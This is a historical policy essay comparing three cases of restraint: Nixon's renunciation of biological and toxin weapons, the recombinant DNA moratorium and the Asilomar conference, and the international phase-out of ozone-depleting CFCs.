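The evidence about motives is much fuller for biological weapons, which spread living organisms such as anthrax bacteria to cause disease in people, animals or crops. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give them up, although no treaty required it to and the Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. The government has since declassified many of the papers, including minutes of two meetings at which officials debated the choice, so historians can compare what officials told one another with what Nixon told the public.

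### The programme and its critics

The army developed germ weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland, tested them in the open air at Dugway in Utah and manufactured them at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, according to the National Defense University's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*. The army had two kinds of bacteria to kill people, three agents to make them ill, and two fungi to destroy wheat and rice. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes the programme as having only just reached fruition after 25 years of work. Stocks of the lethal agents were still small and included 220 pounds of anthrax.

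Most of the scandals that brought the programme to public attention involved chemicals. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway after an aircraft sprayed nerve gas in a test. Opponents of the Vietnam War condemned American forces for using tear gas and herbicides there. According to the chronology CBW Events, a February 1969 television report on chemical weapons caught the attention of Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from Buffalo, who later said it had shown how little Congress knew about such programmes. Because critics and officials used one label, CBW, for both chemical and biological warfare, anger about chemical weapons extended to biological ones.

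On 30 April 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review of the country's chemical and biological weapons programmes. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the review in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969), a footnote to which quotes Laird's worry about the programmes, the policy behind them and "our public posture". The departments' joint report, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), attributed the controversy partly to incidents in testing, transport, disposal and overseas storage. It also conceded that the country had never had a fully developed policy on either kind of weapon.

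### The arguments in the secret papers

The National Security Council staff summarised the case against germ weapons for officials who met on 30 October. Lethal agents could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict or confine their effects. It would take time to notice an attack, strike back and wait for the enemy to fall ill. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, germs would probably add nothing to the damage from nuclear weapons. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". They also expected political damage from every option that kept an offensive programme, and called the damage from keeping the full arsenal unacceptable.

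Laird agreed that germ weapons deterred nobody, but he was more worried about losing chemical weapons. Giving up germ weapons was partly a way to protect the chemical ones. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014) reprints the minutes of the council's meeting with Nixon on 18 November, where Laird complained that people who opposed biological warfare "also go against chemical warfare". He thought the country needed chemical weapons for deterrence and was "on the verge of losing" them. The evening before, he had told Kissinger by telephone that biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone".

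Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the armed services, wanted to keep a full capability. According to the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), their representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, argued on 30 October that the services needed offensive weapons to test their defences. He said a nonlethal agent could also help in attacking an island by giving people there a high fever for a week or ten days. He added that if a treaty ever limited nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet germ arsenal without one of its own. When Kissinger asked whether the fever might kill people who were already weak, Vannoy acknowledged that some would die, possibly including children and the elderly.

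General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made much the same case to Nixon, adding that the programme was cheap and that nobody could easily verify what the enemy had. Later in the meeting he said that the Chiefs did not "feel as strongly about BW as about CW" and would like a minimal defensive research programme. Wheeler had largely abandoned his argument before Nixon decided, although Time's *Defense* reported that Nixon had "rebuffed the generals' argument".

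The science advisers also made practical arguments against germ weapons. Over the summer the President's Science Advisory Committee had recommended renouncing them and destroying the stocks. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, describes a top-secret memo in which Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed the recommendation and urged heavy publicity to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". DuBridge told Nixon that a disease might incubate for two weeks and that retaliation might take two more. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave Kissinger, his former colleague, studies showing that the weapons carried high risks and had limited use.

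Germ weapons were also cheap, which was a drawback for a country that already had nuclear ones. The council's staff noted that virtually any industrial nation could produce biological agents. When Kissinger asked on 30 October whether countries could acquire germ weapons before nuclear ones, everyone agreed that they could. By improving germ weapons, the United States would therefore be showing poorer states how to threaten its cities without paying for an atomic bomb, though the minutes do not record anyone drawing that conclusion.

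Kissinger raised morality directly only once that afternoon. He asked whether, on moral grounds, the United States would refrain from using germs first even if it could conceal the attack. Ronald Spiers of the State Department replied that he could imagine using them first in some circumstances, though he thought the country would then be using nuclear weapons too. Nobody took up the moral point. The joint report used the word "humane" in its case for keeping the nonlethal agents, which might let troops capture a target with less killing. In these papers, officials gave more weight to other people's moral objections, which they counted as political disadvantages, than to their own.

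### What Nixon told the public

Nixon justified the decision very differently in his written announcement, the *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969). He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and damage the health of future generations.

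| Reason | In the secret papers | In Nixon's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Germs act too slowly and unpredictably to be good weapons | The main argument | Absent |
| Nuclear weapons already deter an attack | Several officials relied on it | Absent |
| Keeping germ weapons would cost support at home and abroad | Counted against every offensive option | Absent |
| Disease could spread out of control | Mainly a defect in the weapon | The main argument, as a danger to mankind |
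| The country must guard against surprise | A reason to continue defensive research | Included as reassurance |

Before Nixon publicly argued that nobody could control biological weapons, his staff had raised the same concern as a problem for military planning. When Kissinger asked whether an epidemic in Western Europe might spread to Eastern Europe, Vannoy answered that the population could be prepared. Nixon presented this military defect as a reason for renunciation that anyone in the world could share.

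Nixon used his strongest moral language about chemical weapons, which he meant to keep for retaliation. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) spoke of outlawing these weapons, whose use had been "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". He had told the council that he wanted "a positive public statement" showing the right leadership. According to Wampler, he afterwards had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved as much.

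The difference between Nixon's decisions on gas and germ weapons is better evidence of his motives than his wording is. Critics had attacked both kinds of weapon together, the same officials had reviewed both, and Nixon announced the results on the same morning. He kept the gas, which most of his advisers thought would deter a Soviet gas attack, and gave up the germ weapons, which few of them thought had any deterrent value. The obvious difference is military usefulness, but political pressure differed too. Laird thought nobody could defend germ warfare in public, while Elliot Richardson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, saw no significant foreign pressure to scrap the gas stocks.

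Military utility does not explain the timing of the renunciation, because germ weapons were no less useful in 1969 than before and the army had only recently got them working properly. Publicity had changed, and this prompted the first full review in over fifteen years. Public disgust probably brought germ weapons to the president's attention, and their low military value then made them easy to give up.

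### Tear gas, herbicides and toxins

Nixon did not mention tear gas or herbicides in his announcement. The secret order that recorded his decisions, which Mauroni reprints, exempted both from the ban on using chemical weapons first. American diplomats had defended tear gas at the United Nations as humanitarian, since soldiers could use it where civilians and enemy troops were mixed. By 1969 American forces were combining it with high explosives, and the council's staff wrote that tear gas had made it "easier to kill the enemy with fewer U.S. casualties".

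On 30 October, Vannoy asked whether "humanitarian" use might include saving American soldiers. Kissinger replied that "humanitarian" usually referred to the victim. Spiers found it distasteful to speak of humanitarian uses at all, and Kissinger agreed, calling it hypocritical. The State Department's lawyers considered the use of tear gas in Vietnam illegal. Nixon settled the matter on 18 November, saying, "We need tear gas and will use it."

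With this exemption, the government kept the weapons it was using and gave up only those it hardly expected to use. The exemption delayed American approval of the Geneva Protocol, which covers germs as well as gas and which Nixon had promised to submit to the Senate. In the State Department's *The Geneva Protocol* (1971), Secretary of State William Rogers urged Nixon to stop all use of herbicides in Vietnam, because he thought this was the only issue still blocking Senate approval. The government acted on the wider issue of tear gas and herbicides in war only after American troops had left Vietnam. Kissinger then told the departments, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 279*, that President Ford was prepared to renounce the first use of both in war, with some exceptions, and that they should consult key senators.

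Toxins were harder to classify. They are poisons made by living organisms, but unlike germs they do not multiply, so officials could have called them chemicals and kept them. Wampler records that the stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. Nixon had not mentioned toxins in November, and at the end of December Kissinger ordered a second review in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*.

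The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of making toxins by any method. DuBridge (1970), in *Revised Paper, dated 4 February 1970, on Toxins (NSSM–85)*, preferred to give up toxins grown from bacteria but let the military develop any that chemists could synthesise. He thought this would satisfy most critics. The Defense Secretary's office also wanted research on synthesis, which was not yet technically possible in the United States. Smith, director of the government's arms control agency, recommended renouncing all toxins in *U.S. Policy on Toxins*. He found the military case unpersuasive and called the political costs "incommensurately high".

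Meselson appealed to both self-interest and morality. In January he sent Kissinger a paper, *What Policy for Toxins?* (Meselson 1970), with a letter arguing that the country "would lose nothing of important value" by treating toxins as biological weapons. He then said he hoped mankind would rule out disease as a weapon of war. A reader could accept the first argument without caring about the second.

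On 20 February 1970 Nixon renounced all toxin weapons, however they were made. He went further than his science adviser and the Defense Department had recommended, which is the best evidence in these papers that concern for reputation or consistency took him beyond what military utility required. He still gave up little, since even the Joint Chiefs thought only one of the toxins deserved more research and development.

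### The 1972 convention and the Soviet programme

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty that would ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. American officials doubted that anyone could enforce it. Vannoy said that without on-site inspections, the United States had "zero capability" to tell whether a country could produce germ weapons. The draft provided for none, and Kissinger told Nixon before the November meeting that no one favoured accepting it as it stood.

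The American renunciation made the treaty much easier to accept. Richard Pedersen of the State Department had pointed out on 30 October that once the United States limited itself, it could argue for the treaty "for what we would get out of it". Kissinger wanted to add this to the arguments for the British draft, and remarked that other governments might not know the United States had already adopted the policy on its own. In 1972 the United States joined more than a hundred other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans possessing the weapons but allows defensive research. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the convention has no formal process for inspections. States are supposed to share information voluntarily and consult one another about suspected violations.

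The Soviet Union also signed the convention, then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency accused Moscow of breaking the convention, but the convention did not provide for inspections. Defectors eventually revealed the scale of the programme, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

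Wampler reports that the Soviets suspected the United States had never given up its own weapons. They had some grounds for this. A retired head of the American programme had claimed in 1964 that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe. The defensive research that Nixon allowed also left room for work on offensive uses. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that the CIA had kept toxins and 100 grams of anthrax despite Nixon's orders. That discovery may have helped keep the Soviet programme going, but it came too late to explain why Moscow expanded the programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

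Several of the American reasons should have persuaded Soviet leaders too. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, and disease would have been just as slow and unpredictable a weapon for its army. Soviet leaders must have judged biological weapons more useful than the Americans did, or had other reasons to want them. Nixon also faced a press, a Congress and voters who could find out what the army was doing and punish him for it. Soviet leaders faced no such domestic pressure, and could avoid nearly all of the stigma by keeping the programme secret.

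American officials knew very little about Soviet thinking when they made the decision. On 30 October the CIA's representative called the information on Soviet germ warfare "at best ambiguous". This ignorance did limited harm because the decision did not depend on reciprocity. Nixon's advisers mostly thought the country would be better off without germ weapons whatever Moscow did. A government that gives up a useful weapon because it trusts a rival to do the same is in far more danger if the rival cheats.

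American restraint may even have made germ weapons more attractive to Soviet planners, who could now hope to be the only superpower that had them. Vannoy had warned of a Soviet capability "not matched by the U.S.", and he was right about the capability. But he did not show that the United States needed to match it. Throughout the years of Soviet cheating, the United States still had the nuclear weapons that Nixon's advisers had relied on.

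## Recombinant DNA: the moratorium of 1974 and its aftermath

Whereas President Nixon renounced the US government's own biological weapons in 1969, the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments began with eleven American scientists, none of whom spoke for a government. They asked biologists worldwide to stop certain experiments. Biologists observed the moratorium for about seven months, then ended it themselves in favour of safety rules that the US National Institutes of Health adopted. Congress considered making such rules law but never did. Scientists, funding agencies and legislators heard different arguments, and only the agencies and legislators act for a state.

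### The technique and the feared hazard

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA at chosen points with restriction enzymes from bacteria. One, EcoRI, left "sticky" ends that would join to any other DNA cut the same way. A researcher could splice a toad gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria then copied the toad gene as they multiplied.

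*E. coli* was the standard laboratory bacterium, but strains of it also live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Biologists worried that a laboratory worker might carry home *E. coli* with a new gene that conferred antibiotic resistance, made a toxin or caused cancer. Nobody had seen this happen or knew how likely it was. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, more and more of the people doing this work were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and were not used to microbiologists' precautions.

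In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, when Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Pollack later called the idea a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg asked other scientists what they thought and postponed putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*.

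Scientists disagreed about whose risk counted. At a meeting on tumour viruses that Berg organised in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss if cancer could be controlled. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, answered that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the experiments or the fame that came from them. His reply is one of the few plainly moral arguments in the scientists' early discussions, whereas the danger to laboratory workers gave researchers a self-interested reason to be careful.

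### How the scientists stopped

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids that researchers could use the enzyme EcoRI to splice DNA from different sources. Someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and on the last morning the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the conference, wrote that some hybrid molecules might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a study committee but did not propose that anyone stop work.

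The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. By then other laboratories were asking for plasmids, and some wanted them for the same kind of tumour virus experiment Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday*. He also remembered Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University saying that if they had any guts, they would tell people not to do these experiments.

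Berg's restraint in 1971 had not restrained anyone else. A common pause could, and it would also keep careful laboratories from falling behind careless ones. The committee did not use that argument in public. In its open letter of July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer et al., 1974), known as the Berg letter, it wrote only of danger. It asked scientists to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. For experiments with other animal DNA, the committee asked for caution but not a halt. It also asked for a government advisory committee and an international meeting early in 1975.

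The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the plasmid technique together, signed. The National Library of Medicine reports that researchers universally observed the moratorium, despite protests from many scientists.

### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. About 90 were American and the rest came from twelve other countries. Berg chose the final list of participants. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore of MIT opened the meeting by warning that if the participants could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

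The agenda covered laboratory safety, but not whether people should move genes between species at all or whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of human beings. Much of the public cared more about these questions. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a 1975 *New York Times* article that connected recombinant DNA with altering humans "to create armies of obedient slaves". The organisers also left out weapons, although the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month later. Cobb (2025) notes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, who had argued against germ weapons to Kissinger, was absent and would have helped the others understand that threat. On the last day a Soviet delegate, whose government was secretly expanding its germ weapons programme, said that a politically divided world could still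 have an undivided scientific community.

The scientists did not agree easily. When one working group proposed an elaborate set of safety rules, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned that the rules might end up "crystallizing into legislation". Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for an end to the moratorium, and Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, proposed what he called biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do no harm. Several participants stayed up that night designing a safer virus for carrying genes.

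On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron said that the public would insist on a say, and that "the public" meant government and the law. Roger Dworkin explained negligence and strict liability, under which a laboratory might have to pay for harm even if it had been careful. He added that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the scientists' research. Fredrickson writes that this talk "stiffened their resolve to close ranks". The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and the next day the participants approved it with only four or five against.

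The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. It recommended that researchers keep deferring a few kinds of experiment, including those that used DNA from highly dangerous organisms or grew more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

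The pause began before the lawyers spoke and before any legislator had proposed a bill, so fear of liability and outside control can't explain it. That fear does help explain why so many quarrelling specialists accepted a text that some had barely had time to read.

### The agencies that paid for the research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most American work with recombinant DNA. Its new advisory committee met the day after Asilomar and adopted the conference statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Over the following year, the committee wrote guidelines that set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and exit showers (P4), and three levels of biological containment. The middle biological level required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

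Donald Fredrickson became director of NIH in 1975, so his accounts are those of an interested party. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he says he insisted on a public hearing because openness would ease tension and help NIH defend its decision. He issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976 without waiting for the environmental study that the law appeared to require. He explains that scientists' adherence to the Asilomar agreement was weakening and that some communities were threatening to regulate or ban the work themselves. He thought federal guidelines would serve the public and also better protect scientists' opportunity to continue their experiments, which gave him a reason to act in addition to safety.

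NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the guidelines, but it had no such power over companies that took no federal money. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency could not both fund the research and regulate it without a conflict of interest.

In Britain, an official working party that included Brenner answered the Berg letter with a report, which the education secretary presented to Parliament in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. British officials then set minimum rules and let them develop case by case under a central body, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, while the Americans wrote a long code. By 1991, according to Fredrickson, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, had statutory authority over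 the work, a legal basis that the American system never had. British scientists had heard much the same evidence as the Americans, so the evidence alone did not settle whether there should be a law.

### The Cambridge city council

On the evening that NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether to allow the research there. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, and several of its own biologists had objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci had fought the university for years over land and parking. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Vellucci and his allies made recombinant DNA a matter of public health, over which cities had broad legal powers. Vellucci asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities. When a Harvard biochemist assured him the work was safe, he recalled once seeing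 dead fish in the Charles River and asked about the sewers.

These arguments differed from the ones at Asilomar. Residents would bear a risk they had not chosen and wanted a say in the decision. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had made the same demand in an open letter to the Asilomar conference, which never formally discussed it.

The council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of eight residents. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* says the board met twice a week through the autumn and heard scientists debate rival safety proposals. Like the Asilomar organisers, the board set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with some additional requirements, and the next month the council agreed, overriding Vellucci.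 The city banned P4 research and set up its own biohazards committee.

Time called the city's standards only slightly stricter than the federal ones. Baltimore still complained to MIT's provost that he could not do experiments that NIH allowed, writing, "We need to be cloning now." But a board of residents had studied the question for months and had not banned the research, which ought to have reassured scientists who expected the public to panic.

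### Why Congress passed no law

Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months after Asilomar. *Germ Line Gene Editing* quotes his complaint that the scientists there "were making public policy" and doing it in private. Late in 1975 he proposed a national commission to study scientific breakthroughs, but the bill did not pass the Senate. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978.

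Many researchers wanted a federal law at first because they feared a different set of rules in every city. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that they urged Congress that spring to set uniform national guidelines. They turned against the idea when they saw Kennedy's plan for a national commission, with non-biologists in six of its eleven seats. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* adds that the commission would license laboratories and send inspectors, and that scientists who broke the rules could face fines of up to $10,000 a day. Scientific societies lobbied hard against the bills. In New York, Zinder, who in 1974 had wanted to tell people to stop, helped persuade Governor Hugh Carey to veto a restrictive state bill, which Carey called a restriction of academic freedom.

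Lobbying was not the only reason the federal bills failed. Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper for the House health subcommittee, maintained that Congress, the White House, NIH and most scientists had always agreed on the substance, extending the NIH safety standards to everyone. He blamed the failure on scientists who did not understand administrative law and on a flood of procedural amendments. He was promoting a simpler bill at the time and had reason to play down the disagreement, but even he expected a fight over whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Universities lobbied for an override and environmental groups against it. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the chairman of a House committee asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) also mentions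 personal animosity between the two House chairmen whose support the legislation needed.

Legislators therefore heard that the danger was smaller than people had feared, that regulation would hold back medicine and free inquiry, and that the proposed rules were badly drafted. They also had a working alternative in the NIH guidelines, without which it would have been much harder to argue for leaving the matter to scientists.

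### How the rules loosened

The experts who wrote the 1976 guidelines knew a great deal about genes but rather little about epidemics. In June 1977 NIH held a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to bring together what was known about the bacteria in use. The workshop led scientists to conclude that there was no serious risk of *E. coli* K-12, the weakened laboratory strain, turning into an epidemic germ. The guidelines restricted some of the experiments that would have measured the danger. One plaintiff sued to stop a government experiment designed to assess the risk, but lost in March 1978.

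Revised guidelines that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments and lowered the containment required for others. The government also added more members of the public to the NIH advisory committee. Fredrickson accepted this change with reservations but later thought it had calmed the political dispute. Several industrial countries loosened their rules at about the same time, and in the early 1980s local institutions took over most of the remaining oversight in the United States.

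Commercial hopes were growing too. In 1977 researchers put the rat gene for insulin into bacteria, which suggested that bacteria might be able to make human medicines. Large-scale production needed far more than the ten litres of culture that scientists had treated as a threshold, and by 1980 companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were voluntarily submitting their plans to the NIH committee. But few private laboratories used the technique when the Falmouth workshop met, so new evidence about *E. coli* probably did more than industry to cause the first relaxation. The two causes are harder to separate after 1980.

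The effect of money is clearest in Cambridge. Vellucci voted against the revised ordinance of 1981 that opened the way for the biotechnology company Biogen. A year later, according to Scheffler, Vellucci privately told the head of another company, the Genetics Institute, that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the firm in the city for its taxes and jobs. The companies had also changed their minds about regulation. The Genetics Institute had tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but left because of the opposition it met. Biogen helped Cambridge revive and rewrite its ordinance, because a company about to spend millions of dollars on a building preferred strict rules that would not suddenly change.

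### Precaution or self-protection

LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, defends the scientists in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He argues that nobody in 1974 could estimate the danger, and that the caution delayed the research by two or three years at most. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, also call the outcome a "remarkable success story", though they think the fears expressed at Asilomar were greatly overstated.

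Critics have always suspected that molecular biologists were protecting themselves. One, quoted by Time, called them "incendiaries" for wanting to do their own policing. Scheffler cites the scholar Herbert Gottweis, who argued that the system of graded risks gave critics room to object while leaving molecular biologists in charge. Some of the scientists' later actions fit this suspicion. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how Watson campaigned against any legislation from 1975 and regretted having supported the moratorium. In 1980 and 1981 some of the organisers of Asilomar supported turning the remaining mandatory guidelines into a voluntary code.

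Self-protection is a poor explanation for the Berg letter, though. Scientists who cared only about their freedom would have kept quiet in 1974, when few outsiders were paying attention. By speaking up, they invited the hearings and lawsuits that followed. In March 1977, with Congress considering severe penalties, a television interviewer pressed Berg on whether he regretted speaking up. "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," he answered, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*. The desire for autonomy explains what happened after the pause much better, including the narrow agenda at Asilomar and the resistance to Kennedy's commission. By 1977 scientists also had better evidence that the work was safe, so their opposition to a law does not show that their earlier worry was insincere.

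Historians have recently questioned how much the scientists' own decisions mattered. An article in Issues in Science and Technology describes their self-policing as a small part of a much larger process, in which cities negotiated their own rules. Scheffler counts ninety communities in Greater Boston that had regulated recombinant DNA by 2024, mostly with companies in mind. This research corrects accounts that credit a few wise scientists at a conference, but the 1974 pause still came first, and no public body had required it.

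### How far this was a case of persuading a state

Little of this story is about persuading a state to restrain itself. NIH, a government agency, accepted limits on research it funded, on the advice of scientists whose judgment it already relied on. Congress and the governor of New York were persuaded to regulate the technology less than some politicians wanted. No army had asked for recombinant DNA, and governments did not have to worry that a rival would gain a military advantage during a seven-month pause in a few kinds of experiment.

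The moratorium shows that people who control a technology can stop quickly because of a possible danger, without waiting for an accident. Stopping was easier in this case because relatively few laboratories could do the work, most of the American ones depended on the same funder, and the scientists had named the experiments to stop and promised a meeting to reconsider. Vermeer (2024) compares recent calls to pause some AI research with this moratorium in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*.

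We don't know whether the restraint would have lasted if the danger had proved real while the profits grew. Scientists came to think the work was safer just as companies began to consider it valuable, so they never had to choose between a serious hazard and a large reward.

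## Ozone-depleting chemicals: restraint that paid for itself

The makers and users of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had to weigh a large reward against a serious hazard. CFCs cooled refrigerators and air conditioners and pushed the spray out of aerosol cans, and they earned companies billions of dollars. From 1974 scientists suspected that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the ground from the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs, and every country has since joined.

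### How CFCs harm the countries that make them

CFCs once looked like an unusually safe product. Earlier refrigerants could catch fire or poison people, while CFCs hardly react with anything. For the same reason they last for decades, some for more than a century, and drift up intact into the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens there. Ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off the CFC molecules, and a chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

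Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and starts again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Bromine from halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers, does similar damage. The loss is worst over Antarctica in spring. A ring of strong winds there traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere, and the cloud particles help chlorine and bromine destroy ozone (NOAA, 2026).

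A country that releases CFCs injures its own people as well as others, unlike an army that fires gas shells to injure someone else. The gases spread around the whole world and thin the ozone layer, which then lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, who were the majority in most of the countries that used CFCs heavily. The United States alone accounted for nearly half of world use in the mid-1970s.

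### The American aerosol ban and European resistance

American consumers acted before their government did. After newspapers and television reported the 1974 findings, consumers cut demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), a legal scholar's comparison of the ozone and Kyoto climate treaties. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and so endanger the public. The next year the EPA banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95 percent. The ban cost little, since few people depend on spray cans. The EPA imposed it despite objections from DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, one of whose executives had told senators that the theory of ozone depletion was "purely speculative".

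European governments had the same science but mostly adopted no binding rules. Their voters were less interested, and manufacturers warned that regulation would destroy tens of thousands of jobs. The British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), another of the largest producers, whose CFC exports earned foreign currency. European companies soon overtook American ones as the main source of CFCs.

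The Reagan administration was sceptical at first. In 1982 American delegates said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had learned since. In 1983 the administration nevertheless began asking other governments to copy the ban. This would cost the United States little, because it had already paid for its own ban, and it would benefit from other countries' bans. A ban would have cost Britain much more, and in 1985 European officials were still accusing the Americans of "scare-mongering".

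### Why DuPont changed sides

In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent since 1957. A review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded in 1986 that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses elsewhere. That year DuPont endorsed an international freeze on CFC emissions, though it still denied that CFCs were an imminent hazard.

Sunstein thinks DuPont's reasons remain unclear. Bad publicity probably mattered, since CFCs were not profitable enough to be worth much embarrassment. DuPont had also made progress on substitutes, but it needed a common rule to benefit from them. If only American law restricted CFCs, foreign competitors could go on selling them cheaply. Restrictions in nearly every country would leave customers everywhere needing something new, and DuPont expected to be better at making it than its rivals. So the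 company warned that an agreement had to be as broad as possible, or production would move to countries outside it. European officials suspected that American producers had already developed the substitutes in secret.

Public alarm about cancer had led to the 1978 ban, which helped to create this interest. The ban shrank the American market for CFCs, so the industry that had opposed it had less to lose from a treaty and more reason to look for alternatives.

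### The fight inside the Reagan administration

DuPont had endorsed only a freeze, but by early 1987 American negotiators were asking for a cut of 95 percent. Paul Gigot, a young White House aide, complained in a February memo that the administration might find itself "allied with Germany's Green Party". The memo is among the declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition, with support from the budget office and the trade representative. They reopened the scientific questions and resisted any cut deeper than 20 percent. Secretary of State George Shultz and the EPA wanted a second stage that would bring the total cut to 50 percent. In June, Richard Benedick, the chief negotiator, warned his superiors of "deep agency divisions".

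The State Department relied heavily on appeals to self-interest. It argued that if the talks failed, American courts would probably force the EPA to restrict CFCs anyway, and American companies would bear the cost while foreign ones did not. This was a shrewd argument to use on officials who disliked regulation, because it implied that they would get regulation with or without a treaty. The department also argued that reversing course would embarrass the United States abroad.

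In May the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, finished a cost-benefit study. The economists estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, and that cutting another 30 percent would prevent 78,700 more. They put the benefits of the freeze and first cut at roughly 100 times the costs, without counting cataracts, nonfatal skin cancers or effects unrelated to health.

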